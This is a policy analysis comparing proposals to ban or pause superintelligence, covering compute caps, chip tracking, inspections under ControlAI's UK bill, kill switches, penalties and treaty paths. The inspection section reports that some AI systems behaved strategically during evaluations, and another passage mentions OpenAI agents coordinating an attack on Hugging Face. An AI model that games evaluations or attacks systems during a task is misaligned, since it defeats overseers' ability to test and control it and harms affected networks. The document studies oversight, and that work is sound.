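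Tracking is the part of MIRI's programme that a country could most easily begin alone. Appendix B calls for governments to start tracking chips, locate data centres, including secret ones, and learn how smugglers operate, but it contains no cap on training. Once the agreement was in force, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100s into a declared facility and submit a list with serial numbers, which it would then update every 90 days. States would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A country that had kept a national register for years could probably meet the 120-day deadline, but I doubt that one starting from nothing could.

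Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming specific owners. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch had found the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. MIRI's team thinks smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

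A national government has better tools than Epoch. It can demand sales records, offer to buy unwanted chips, and send police to a suspicious building. It would still find large owners much more easily than small ones.

### Controls built into the chips

A register shows who has a chip, and a control in the hardware can limit what the owner does with it. Phones already work this way, since a thief cannot use a phone that its owner has locked remotely. Keep the Future Human describes five such controls for AI chips, run by a "governor", which could be the manufacturer or an authority:

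- **Location.** The governor sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 150 km.
- **Approved connections.** The chip exchanges data only with other chips on a list, which limits the size of the cluster.
- **Metering.** The chip performs a set amount of work and then needs new permission.
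- **A speed limit.** The chip, or the cluster, runs a model no faster than the governor allows.
- **Proof of training.** The chip produces a signed record of the code, data and computing power that went into a model.

Metering is the control behind Aguirre's 10^18 FLOP/s threshold, which is about 1,000 H100s.

MIRI's team adds a simpler method that requires no new chip. With current techniques, chips training a model exchange far more data than chips running one. If engineers connected a cluster with slow cables, the owner could keep serving customers but not train a large model.

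Experts disagree about whether the built-in controls are ready. Keep the Future Human claims the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. MIRI's team believes current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass the controls. It estimates that good solutions would take two to five years, though less secure ones could be ready within months. It wants inspectors at the sites until then. Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that some mechanisms, particularly those that need hardware changes, are not ready.

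Much of the disagreement is about who might cheat. MIRI's team is designing a treaty that has to withstand cheating by China or the United States, either of which could assign hundreds of engineers to breaking a chip's security. A country in its first phase mostly has to deal with companies inside its borders, whose directors it can prosecute, so imperfect controls may be enough. Owners of existing chips could still refuse to install the new software, as MIRI's team points out, so the law would have to require it.

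### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A fixed cap lets through more capable models as training methods improve, and a simple formula shows how fast.

If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, a cap of C will after t years permit what would have taken C × g^t at the start. To find when it will permit a model that once took N, set the two equal and solve for t:

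t = ln(N/C) / ln(g)

A model that now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train uses 500 times MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, so N/C is 500. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor (g) of about 3 each year. At that rate, the model could be trained within the cap after ln(500)/ln(3), or about 5.7 years.

Keep the Future Human cites a lower figure, 2.5, from a study of image recognition. Both estimates are from 2025 or earlier, before AI systems were leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, so the current rate could be higher. The last column below uses 60, a rate neither source suggests, to show what would happen if automated research made progress much faster.

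| Cap or threshold | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 6.8 years | 5.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (the regulator brief's licence) | 4.3 years | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| 10^26 FLOP (the highest limit for Aguirre's exemption) | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 5 months |

Each entry in the table is the time until a developer could train the equivalent of today's 5 × 10^26 model without exceeding the limit. Aguirre's 10^27 cap isn't in the table because it already permits such a model. With g at 3, that cap would permit the equivalent of a 10^28 run in about two years.

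DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's team deliberately set its ban slightly lower, at 10^24. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer could have matched the model with 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2025. The cap therefore probably stopped ruling out models of that capability about a month after MIRI published it.

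Progress is also uneven. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator watching the yearly average would get no warning of another invention like it.

A cap on computing power in one country does little to slow the improvement of algorithms. Researchers elsewhere would continue to publish better methods, and developers under the cap could use them. This is one reason the MIRI agreement would restrict research on algorithms as well as computing power.

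### Which plans allow a lower cap

The obvious remedy is to lower the licence thresholds, which the AI Safety Board could presumably do under the regulator brief without a new law. The brief does not specify how often the board should review the thresholds or what evidence it should use.

Aguirre describes both his caps as "adjustable as appropriate". In his example, the international agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms or raise them if that became safe. He doesn't say who would adjust them in the national stage. The US government could presumably announce a lower figure for its pause, but the industry would lobby hard against it each time.

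The MIRI agreement has the most detailed procedure for changing thresholds. The head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days. After that, it needs the approval of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which can veto it. The technical body can also test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still low enough. This is a sensible design, but a country using the same thresholds before the treaty would have to create its own version of the procedure.

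According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti's draft treaty relied on states meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. At g = 3, the cap would be three times too high by the end of each year, which might be tolerable, but at g = 60 the cap would be useless.

The UK bill has no computing-power threshold to lower. Its offences depend on what a system can do, so better algorithms do not weaken them in the way they would weaken such a threshold.

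Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a rule that a national regulator could adopt. An expert panel would keep a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computing power than any earlier model. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. Because AI tests are imprecise, they would leave a large safety margin. However, a developer that found a more efficient method would have a reason to hide it, since publishing it would tighten the limit on its own work.

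### Finding smaller and smaller clusters

A falling cap on computation eventually applies to clusters that are hard to find. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a regulator would have to cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 2 × 10^21 after 5.7 years to hold the permitted level of ability steady. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in a day and a half. MIRI's agreement leaves clusters of that size unmonitored, and to enforce the lower cap it would have to cover even smaller ones.

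Koopmanschap and Barten's main concern is enforcement, which they divide into three problems: keeping known facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go to known facilities, and finding hidden facilities. They expect the first two to remain manageable as thresholds fall, because inspectors can monitor individual chips and few factories make them. Finding hidden facilities becomes unworkable first, because satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

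MIRI's team similarly estimates that finding 10,000 chips in one place is probably fairly easy, finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Together with the times above, these figures show that some caps are harder to enforce than others. A 5 × 10^26 run completed within two months would need about 100,000 H100s, which is too many to hide. A 10^24 run takes less than two weeks on 1,000 chips. Satellites might not detect that many, so enforcing MIRI's ban already depends on sales records, informants and police work. Enforcing the regulator brief's 100-chip threshold for data centres depends almost entirely on these methods.

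A country that limits only its own companies can accept missing some chips, since it doesn't have to convince a rival that it has found them all. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten's argument supports starting a register early. If officials track every new chip, they only have to search for the existing ones once.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave gaming chips and ordinary processors to further research. The UK bill's definition of computing power likewise covers only hardware designed or configured primarily for AI. Keep the Future Human warns that specialised and ordinary hardware may increasingly overlap as costs fall. If they do, a government would have to monitor home computers or give up the cap, and MIRI's team considers such monitoring morally undesirable even if possible.

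### Is FLOP still the right unit?

Watching large data centres does not easily stop progress in algorithms, because inventing a method takes far less computing power than training a leading model with it. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought this was the plan's main weakness. The MIRI agreement partly addresses the problem by allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors might notice a new technique. But a researcher with 16 H100s could experiment for a week at a time without reaching that level.

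A second objection is that training compute is no longer a good measure of a system's abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the abilities of powerful systems increasingly come from the software around the models and the computing power used to run them, as well as from training. It expects rules based on training compute to go out of date quickly. A company can give the same model more computing time for each task, or have hundreds of copies work together, without using any more training compute.

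Aguirre's limit on running speed is the only cap aimed directly at this, and its effect depends on how officials count computing power. His appendix defines the computing power behind an output as every calculation that could have changed it. Under this definition, the OpenAI agents that coordinated their attack in July would count together because each agent's messages influenced the others, but a million customers' separate conversations with a chatbot would not. The appendix also offers a shortcut, using the speed of the whole cluster running the model, which would count all those conversations together. A company serving the public from 200,000 H100s could therefore exceed the limit under the shortcut while staying well below it under the definition.

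Training totals also depend on which computation officials count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes disagreement about whether a threshold should cover only initial training or also later training and use. The regulator brief does not specify which, so a developer could do 9 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training, add the same amount later, and claim that neither part needed a licence.

Aguirre includes both, along with the computing power used to prepare the data. If a small model learns from the answers of a large one, a common technique called distillation, the large model's training counts too. This prevents a developer from claiming that the small model took little computing power to train. However, he leaves out models that were tried and discarded, so a company could train twenty versions and report only the one it kept. MIRI's definition of a training run includes such searches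 when they are large-scale.

Numerical precision also matters, because a chip can do more operations per second if each one is less precise. Under the MIRI agreement, officials would count the actual operations or their equivalent at standard precision, whichever is higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that memory speed and the connections between chips limit what a cluster can do, but they would keep these measures for closer investigations because FLOP is a clearer trigger. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, PauseAI's threshold also includes a model's number of parameters, a measure that would catch very large models but not small ones trained for a long time.

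Better accounting can close most of these loopholes, but it cannot stop the relationship between training compute and ability from changing. How much that matters depends on what the threshold is for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) recommends using thresholds as a first filter, to pick out models for closer attention. The regulator brief mostly uses its 10^25 figure this way, and applies its four prohibitions to models of any size, so a dangerous model below the threshold would still be illegal. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money.

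A ban that relies only on a computing cap has no such second check. Aguirre's 10^27 cap would let through a superintelligence efficient enough to stay under it if his rules on liability and licences also failed to stop it. MIRI's 10^24 cap leaves a wider margin but would also stop many more models that pose no danger. MIRI's team would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A country adopting the same cap on its own would need similar exceptions from the first day, and officials who could tell medical models from general models labelled as medical.

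## Regulators, inspections, shutdown powers and penalties

ControlAI has proposed two different ways to enforce its rules. In its regulator brief, the independent regulator formed from a country's AI safety institute would include an AI Safety Board, which could order a company to shut down a model or an application. A new group of scientists would advise the board. The UK bill would instead give the enforcement powers to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security. The Home Secretary could delegate these powers to a public authority, but would still hold them and be responsible for their use.

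Sanders and Casar's bill would create a new cabinet-level department. According to their summary, it would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The Standard reports that the House version generally defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year. ControlAI's training licence also uses the 10^25 figure.

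Other members of Congress prefer to use an existing department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. A regulator there could probably start work sooner, since it would have lawyers and offices from the first day. But the department's main purpose is to promote American business, which might make its officials reluctant to stop a leading American company.

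| Plan | Who enforces it | How it could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator brief | Independent regulator | Order from its AI Safety Board |
| *A Narrow Path* | Independent national regulators | Order ending a training run or a whole project |
| UK bill | Home Secretary, or a public authority acting for the Home Secretary | Suspension notice or emergency direction |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause on development, then refusal of approval |
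| Aguirre's plan | US executive and a regulatory agency, with the courts | Court order, or withholding the permission that large chip clusters need to keep computing |

With the last method in the table, the chips stop unless someone renews their permission. Under the other plans, officials have to notice a problem and persuade or force a company to act. PauseAI doesn't name a national enforcer, and the steps MIRI wants countries to take before a treaty are only recommendations.

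### An inspection under the UK bill

If the Home Office heard that a company in London was training a model that had become unusually good at breaking into networks, officials would probably start with a "challenge inspection" under section 25 of ControlAI's May 2026 draft. They can inspect without suspicion if the company has duties under the draft's rules on monitoring computing power or dangerous skills. Otherwise, they need reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is developing a superintelligence or automating AI research, or is about to do either.

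This list of grounds omits the offence of deploying or operating a superintelligence. Officials apparently could not inspect a British firm on suspicion of that offence alone if the firm was running a model that a foreign company had developed and had no monitoring duties itself.

The draft lets inspectors enter business premises without a warrant, at a reasonable time, if they show evidence of their authority. They cannot enter a private home. At business premises, they can examine equipment, copy records and demand explanations. The company must also let them, or specialists working for the government, operate and test its AI systems.

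The inspectors can keep the tests secret from the company by forbidding its staff to watch or record the tests or keep the detailed results. A developer that knew the questions could train its next model to give reassuring answers. The secrecy would be hard to maintain, because the model would normally run on the company's own computers, which may log everything typed into it. Inspectors would have to make sure the logging was off, or move the model to government machines using their power to copy data.

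Secrecy also makes the results harder to use in court. Section 37 allows prosecutors to use information from inspections, but under section 25 the Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions that would not let anyone work out the test methods. Defence lawyers would want to examine those methods before a jury relied on the results, but the draft does not explain how a court should deal with this.

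The model may also detect that it is being tested. In its evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026) cited an international scientific report's finding that some AI systems had behaved strategically during evaluations. A model could therefore pass a secret inspection and behave differently afterwards.

A person who obstructs an inspector, or refuses access without a reasonable excuse, faces up to two years in prison. So does anyone who gives false information about computing power or precautions to conceal something. An executive who risked a life sentence for what the inspectors would find might prefer to keep them out. Higher penalties for obstruction would reduce this temptation, and so would letting a court treat a refusal as evidence of the main offence.

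### Suspension notices and emergency directions

If the inspectors found a problem, officials should send the company a preservation notice no later than the order to stop work, because a company that knows it is in trouble has a reason to delete its training records. The notice requires the company to keep specified data or equipment unchanged. The Home Secretary only has to reasonably consider that the material may be relevant to an investigation or to other work under the Act.

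A suspension notice is harder to justify. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe both that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The notice can stop a single training run or the use of a whole cluster. It must specify how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum.

The draft gives no right of appeal against either notice. A company could still ask the High Court for judicial review, but judges in such cases mainly decide whether a minister acted lawfully and would be reluctant to replace the Home Secretary's view of a technical danger with their own.

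Under section 29, the Home Secretary can issue an emergency direction if a model's ability in one of the bill's listed skills, such as hacking, has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security. No breach of the law is required. The direction can require the developer or operator to stop an activity, restrict the use of its equipment, or take any other necessary and proportionate step. It lasts at most six months.

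The draft attaches more conditions to this power than to a suspension notice because the power can interrupt a lawful business. The Home Secretary must state the evidence, weigh the effect on the company, and consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Renewing a direction requires a fresh review and a statement of reasons to Parliament, but not a parliamentary vote. The draft sets no limit on renewals, so a company that had done nothing wrong could have to leave its best model switched off for years, and the draft provides no compensation.

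The July attack on Hugging Face would have been a plausible case for an emergency direction if OpenAI had been running the agents in Britain. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and a minister could not have issued a direction without knowing about it. The draft does not impose a general duty on developers to report incidents. It does require the Home Secretary to prepare plans for dangerous systems, involving the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services, and to test those plans in an exercise every six months.

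### Switching off a data centre

An emergency direction goes to a person who develops or operates the AI system, and a cloud company that only rents out chips may do neither. If a foreign developer ignored the Home Secretary while its model ran in a British data centre, officials might have no clear power under section 29 to make the data centre's owner turn it off. They could not easily use a suspension notice either, unless the owner had broken the law or was likely to.

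ControlAI's kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers order data centres in the UK to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse regularly. Ministers would have to give as much notice as possible so that an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, the operator could not restart until it had reduced the risk and set up monitoring.

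TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a kill switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it. This is right for a model with copies in several countries, because the other copies would keep running. But if a dangerous model is running only in Britain, or is using British chips to attack British networks, one country's switch could help a great deal.

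Section 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government direct companies to disable equipment when there was a threat to national security. PauseAI UK pointed out in January that nothing required the companies to be able to do so, and compared this to "authority to press a button without ensuring the button exists or works". It also thought the procedure was too slow, because the government would normally have to consult the company first. The government could skip consultation if it would harm national security, but not just because the situation was urgent.

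PauseAI UK was mainly concerned with essential services that come to depend on AI. If a hospital or a power grid cannot function without an AI system, its managers have a strong reason to leave the system running even when it starts to behave strangely, because switching it off would cause immediate and visible harm. PauseAI UK therefore asked Parliament to require the operators of such services to:

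- keep the ability to disable or isolate their AI systems
- be able to run essential functions at a basic level without them
- test both abilities periodically and report the results

Its example of what happens otherwise is the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which was unrelated to AI but crashed about 8.5 million computers, including some in hospitals and emergency services.

These requests are much more modest than the worldwide halt PauseAI campaigns for, because none of them would pause AI development. But they would make a halt easier to enforce, because a minister is more likely to order a shutdown if essential services will keep running.

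Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, describes a comparable US proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Republicans and Democrats sponsored together in July. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems.

### Reports from companies and their staff

Officials will often depend on people inside a company to tell them what it is doing. ControlAI's draft would give the Home Secretary six months from the bill's passage to set up two schemes. The first would let companies that have taken the prescribed precautions self-report accidental results. The second would reduce the liability of anyone who provides important evidence about another person's offence, as long as they come forward before they are under investigation themselves. Competition authorities use similar offers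 to break up cartels, where each member has to worry that another will confess first.

The second scheme would give whistleblowers secure, anonymised ways to contact a law enforcement authority and the same employment protections as other British whistleblowers. Retaliating against them would be a crime. They would be immune from prosecution if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

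The immunity may be narrower than ControlAI intended, and may not protect engineers who worked on an illegal project. It covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the bill, but the offences of building a superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3.

PauseAI UK proposed requiring the government's cyber incident team to pass technical details to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours when an AI system was materially involved in a significant incident at an essential service. The institute could then look for patterns and warn other users of the same model. The requirement would provide little information about AI laboratories, since it would apply only to services such as energy and healthcare.

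### Penalties

| Plan and offence | People | Companies | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill: building or running a superintelligence, or automating AI research | Up to life in prison | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Forfeiture and usually destruction |
| UK bill: ignoring the precautions on dangerous skills | Fine, with the limit left to regulations | Fine, with the limit left to regulations | No specific penalty |
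| UK bill: obstructing inspectors, defying notices or hiding information | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Fine | No specific penalty |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison, or a ten-year ban from the industry for some staff | "Corporate death penalty" | Destruction of a superintelligence |
| Regulator brief | Prosecution, with no sentence specified | Loss of licences | Deletion |
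| Aguirre's plan | Personal liability for gross negligence, and prosecution in the worst cases | Strict liability for damage | Court orders to stop dangerous work |

A company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion could face a fine of up to £2 billion under the UK bill. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover (about £55 million) for each day, which is up to £2.7 million a day, or roughly £1 billion over a year.

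A company that expected a superintelligence to be worth trillions might accept even a fine this large. The fine is also a weak deterrent to a start-up that has raised billions from investors but hasn't begun to sell anything. For any company with a turnover below £180 million, the maximum is £18 million plus the daily fines, however much money it has.

The other penalties are harder to treat as a business expense. Executives could go to prison for life, and the sentencing judge would have to consider how much control each person had and whether they had cooperated. After a conviction, the court would also have to confiscate everything relevant to the offence, including the model, its training data, the code, the hardware and any copies, and then order it all destroyed unless investigators need it.

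Destroying the model makes sense, but destroying the hardware is wasteful because a hospital or university could use the same chips safely. *A Narrow Path* would let regulators auction the assets of companies they dissolve. Section 17 of the draft also makes no exception for chips that belong to someone else. If an offender had rented 10,000 chips from a cloud company that knew nothing about the project, a court applying the section literally would have to order the chips destroyed.

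The American penalties are harsher on companies. Sanders and Casar's summary does not explain the "corporate death penalty", but the government could revoke a company's right to operate, dissolve it and seize its assets, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, an article from Hong Kong's HK01. Staff who do not make decisions could face the ten-year ban from the industry. The summary compares the 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors kept the prison term and the corporate penalty in their statement of 23 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

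States charter most American companies, so the federal government usually cannot dissolve one by cancelling its charter. Reason's account of the bill refers to "federally chartered AI companies", which suggests that the sponsors want AI developers to hold federal charters that the government could cancel.

A company cannot treat dissolution as a cost of doing business, and its investors would lose their whole investment. However, the threat of dissolution may be less credible than the threat of a large fine. Dissolving a leading AI company would cut off its customers and put thousands of people out of work, so prosecutors might hesitate to seek it for anything less than a clear attempt to build a superintelligence.

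The regulator brief has the quickest remedies, since it would apparently let the regulator revoke licences and delete systems without waiting for a criminal trial. Under the UK bill, automatic forfeiture and destruction come only after a conviction, so a dangerous model would have to stay securely switched off for the years a trial might take. However, a regulator that deleted a model by mistake could not restore it. A legislature using the brief could require a judge's approval before any deletion.

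### Errors in the draft UK bill

Read literally, the penalty in section 20 for ignoring precautions would not apply to any developer. Section 20 covers "an offence under section 13(7)", but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) sets out when the Home Secretary must review the government's own assessment. Two other sections refer to section 14(1), although section 14 has no subsections.

British courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake, but they are more cautious if the correction would expose someone to punishment. Parliament could easily fix the references before passing the bill, and the version Sobel presented in September may already be correct. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes that version's definition of superintelligence, which has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". ControlAI may have lightly edited the text,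 although a one-word difference could also be a copying error.

### How far the UK bill applies abroad

Section 38 limits the bill's offences to activities for which a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A company with its researchers in London could not avoid the offences by renting chips in Norway, because much of the technical work would still happen in Britain. It would not commit an offence if it moved the whole project abroad, including the researchers.

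The bill also applies to people abroad who direct, control or materially influence illegal work in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, so executives of its American parent company could be liable if they approved an illegal project there. A court could consider who authorised the project, paid for it or allocated its computing power.

Bringing those executives to trial would be difficult. Extradition from the United States generally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and building a superintelligence is not a crime there. The Sanders–Casar bill would probably change this.

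The British law would have another gap for foreign models with users in Britain. A company could develop a superintelligence in California and run it there for customers in Manchester. Unless a substantial part of its operation took place in Britain, the company would not break the law by serving them, and the Home Secretary could not enforce an emergency direction against it.

The US bill may restrict investors more widely than the British draft. According to Reason, it would forbid anyone from funding a banned system. Under the British draft, funding matters mainly as evidence that someone influenced work in the UK, so a London investor could probably fund a project carried out entirely abroad.

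ControlAI, which also advised on the US bill, accepts that a national law cannot stop development abroad, according to Mynet.

### Would the enforcers be independent?

*A Narrow Path* depends on national regulators being independent enough from politicians to shut down projects and prosecute people. One critic concluded that such independence is unrealistic in China because regulators there face pressure from the central government, local governments and the companies those governments support.

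The critic's best example is air pollution. Between 2013 and 2017, China's central government wanted cleaner air, but officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local officials now compete for AI laboratories and data centres much as they once did for factories, so they might help a favoured company get through its inspections. The critic also expects little resistance to misconduct inside companies. The retailer Pinduoduo put malicious software in its apps to collect users' data, and its internal oversight bodies were too weak to stop it.

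The critic would aim for regulators that are competent, transparent and subject to outside checks, rather than independent, and points to China's nuclear power industry. Its regulators answer to ministries led by the Communist Party, but international inspectors also visit. That remedy is of limited use in a first phase, because no international body can send AI inspectors until countries agree to create one.

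The objection affects the regulator brief most, because ControlAI offers every country the same design, which depends on the regulator's independence. The objection is less serious in countries where regulators can already defy ministers and large companies, and where courts protect them when they do.

The UK bill has a different weakness because it relies on the Home Secretary instead of an independent regulator. Almost all of the enforcement powers are optional, so a Home Secretary who wanted AI investment could decline to inspect anyone. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, which his government does not support. If Parliament passed it anyway, a minister from that government would be responsible for enforcing it. The Home Secretary is also responsible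 for MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and would have to investigate MI5 if it built a banned system. Section 31 allows the Home Secretary to give these powers to an independent authority, which would help, but does not require it.

The American department would be just as political, because the president would appoint its secretary. According to The Standard, the House version of the bill would keep the pause in place until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, so a president who opposed the law could not restart AI development by leaving the department empty. Appointing a friendly secretary who quickly wrote weak rules would work better. The Senate could refuse to confirm that person, but the department's expert board could only advise.

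Aguirre's liability rules depend least on who is in government, because people harmed by an AI system could sue its developer even if every official wanted to protect the company. But most of these lawsuits would come after the harm, so to prevent it, his plan still needs officials who are willing to refuse developers permission.

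## When each measure takes effect and how it leads to a treaty

Six of the seven plans anticipate an international agreement, but they differ on what a country should do about its own developers in the meantime. The two bills would ban superintelligence domestically regardless of what other countries did, and *A Narrow Path* also starts with bans. Aguirre would have the United States pause its largest training runs but keep the option of restarting them. MIRI's team wants governments to first build the means of stopping AI, then stop it together under a treaty.

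| Plan | Starts at once | Waits for regulations or a new agency | Waits for other countries | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill | Ban on superintelligence, three months after the bill becomes law | Limits on precursors | Nothing | Repeal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence, and pause on other advanced AI | Federal approval of advanced AI | Nothing | Repeal for the ban; a working department for the pause |
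| *A Narrow Path* | The bans in Phase 0 | Licences | Part of the enforcement, and Phase 1 | No stated event |
| Regulator brief | Not specified | Everything, since a regulator has to enforce it | Nothing | Not specified |
| Aguirre's plan | US request to stop runs above the cap | Registration and chip controls, within about a year | Legally binding caps | Other countries' refusal to pause, or an international decision to lift the cap |
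| PauseAI's proposal | National pause | Not specified | Global pause, and approval of training runs | Proof that people can build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
| MIRI agreement | Chip tracking, and government assessment of models | Controls in hardware, which need more research | Ban on large training runs, and limits on research | An international judgement that the danger has passed |

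A legislature using the regulator brief would have to add a start date. It could omit an end date, since licensing laws usually stay in force until repealed.

### The UK bill's first year

Suppose the bill received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 1 January 2027. Under ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the first year would look like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The ban on developing, deploying and operating superintelligence takes effect |
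| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for the first ministerial meeting, the self-reporting and whistleblowing schemes, and the plans for dangerous systems |
| 31 December 2027 | Deadline for the second ministerial meeting, and end of the period that the first annual report covers |
| No deadline | List of precursor skills, ban on automated AI research, precautions during training, and record-keeping by cloud companies |

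The measures in the last row are the most likely to affect companies soon, and all of them depend on regulations. Hacking counts as a precursor skill, and automated AI research counts as an accelerant, only once the Home Secretary has specified them. Until then, a company in London could hand its whole research programme to AI systems without committing the offence in section 14. A prosecutor could still try to prove that the work was meant to facilitate superintelligence, but could not rely on section 7(2) or the presumption of substantial risk.

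The Home Secretary could not issue emergency directions at first either. These apply only when a model's ability in a specified skill becomes dangerous, and on 1 April there might be no specified skills.

A willing minister could avoid most of this delay by using the first three months to prepare the regulations. The precautions would probably still come late, because the Home Secretary has to give Parliament the precautionary assessment first. An unwilling minister could take much longer. The draft says the Home Secretary "must" specify the skills. Courts usually expect a minister to perform such a duty within a reasonable time, but somebody would have to sue. Parliament could fix this by applying the six-month deadline the draft already sets for the whistleblowing scheme.

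The offences apply from April, but the whistleblowers' immunity from prosecution might not exist until the end of June. An engineer who wanted to report an illegal project in May might therefore have to wait or risk prosecution.

The draft makes no exception for projects already under way. A company that was building a superintelligence in March would have to stop by 1 April, and each day it continued after that would be an offence.

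ControlAI included no expiry date, and nothing requires Parliament to review the ban. The main objection to this order is that it would bind Britain indefinitely, whatever other countries did. Leahy and Alfour think a country loses little by giving up superintelligence alone but a great deal by giving up precursors. This partly answers the objection, but it defends the ban that starts in April much better than the limits on precursors that follow, which would also apply only in Britain and have no end date.

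### What the duty to negotiate requires

Under section 32, the Home Secretary must "seek to secure" a treaty. This is a duty to try, and a minister whose efforts failed would not have broken the law. But the section also lists what the treaty should contain:

- a ban on superintelligence in every member country
- monitoring and restriction of precursors
- inspections and other ways of checking that members comply
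- a procedure for more countries to join
- measures to induce other countries to join

A government could hardly claim to have met the duty by signing a joint statement of concern.

The duty to hold meetings is easier to satisfy. The draft requires a ministerial-level international meeting in each half of the calendar year but doesn't specify how many countries must attend, so a conversation with one foreign minister might qualify. The only governments it requires the Home Secretary to engage with are those of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary can decide whether to engage with other countries, including China, although MIRI and Aguirre both put the United States and China at the centre of the negotiations.

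The Foreign Office normally leads on treaties, but the bill gives the job to the Home Secretary, whose department mostly deals with crime, borders and domestic security.

The annual report gives Parliament some way to apply pressure. In the first one, the Home Secretary must set out the government's negotiating objectives and assess where it could pursue them. Every report must cover the meetings held and the steps taken towards a treaty. The draft sets no deadline for publishing the report after the year ends, and the Home Secretary may move sensitive material into a restricted annex, so the public might not find out why talks had stalled.

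The Home Secretary must have a plan ready in case the talks fail and another country starts building a superintelligence. The plan must cover sharing information with the Five Eyes governments and keeping the government and essential infrastructure running.

### The US bill's ban and pause

Sanders and Casar's summary gives no end date for the ban on superintelligence. The pause on other advanced AI lasts until the new department is running and has established "clear rules and model review processes". The sponsors say they want safe and secure development, so they apparently expect work on most other advanced AI to resume eventually. If the pause didn't come first, companies could build these systems while officials were still writing the rules.

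The difficulty with this order is that nobody knows how long the pause would last. The European Union needed more than three years for its AI Act, and an American department would have to hire experts before it could write any rules. Any delay would hold up all developers, including those whose models were harmless. But companies would have a strong reason to want the department funded and staffed quickly, which is unusual for an industry facing a new regulator. They would also have a reason to want the rules finished quickly, even if the rules were poor.

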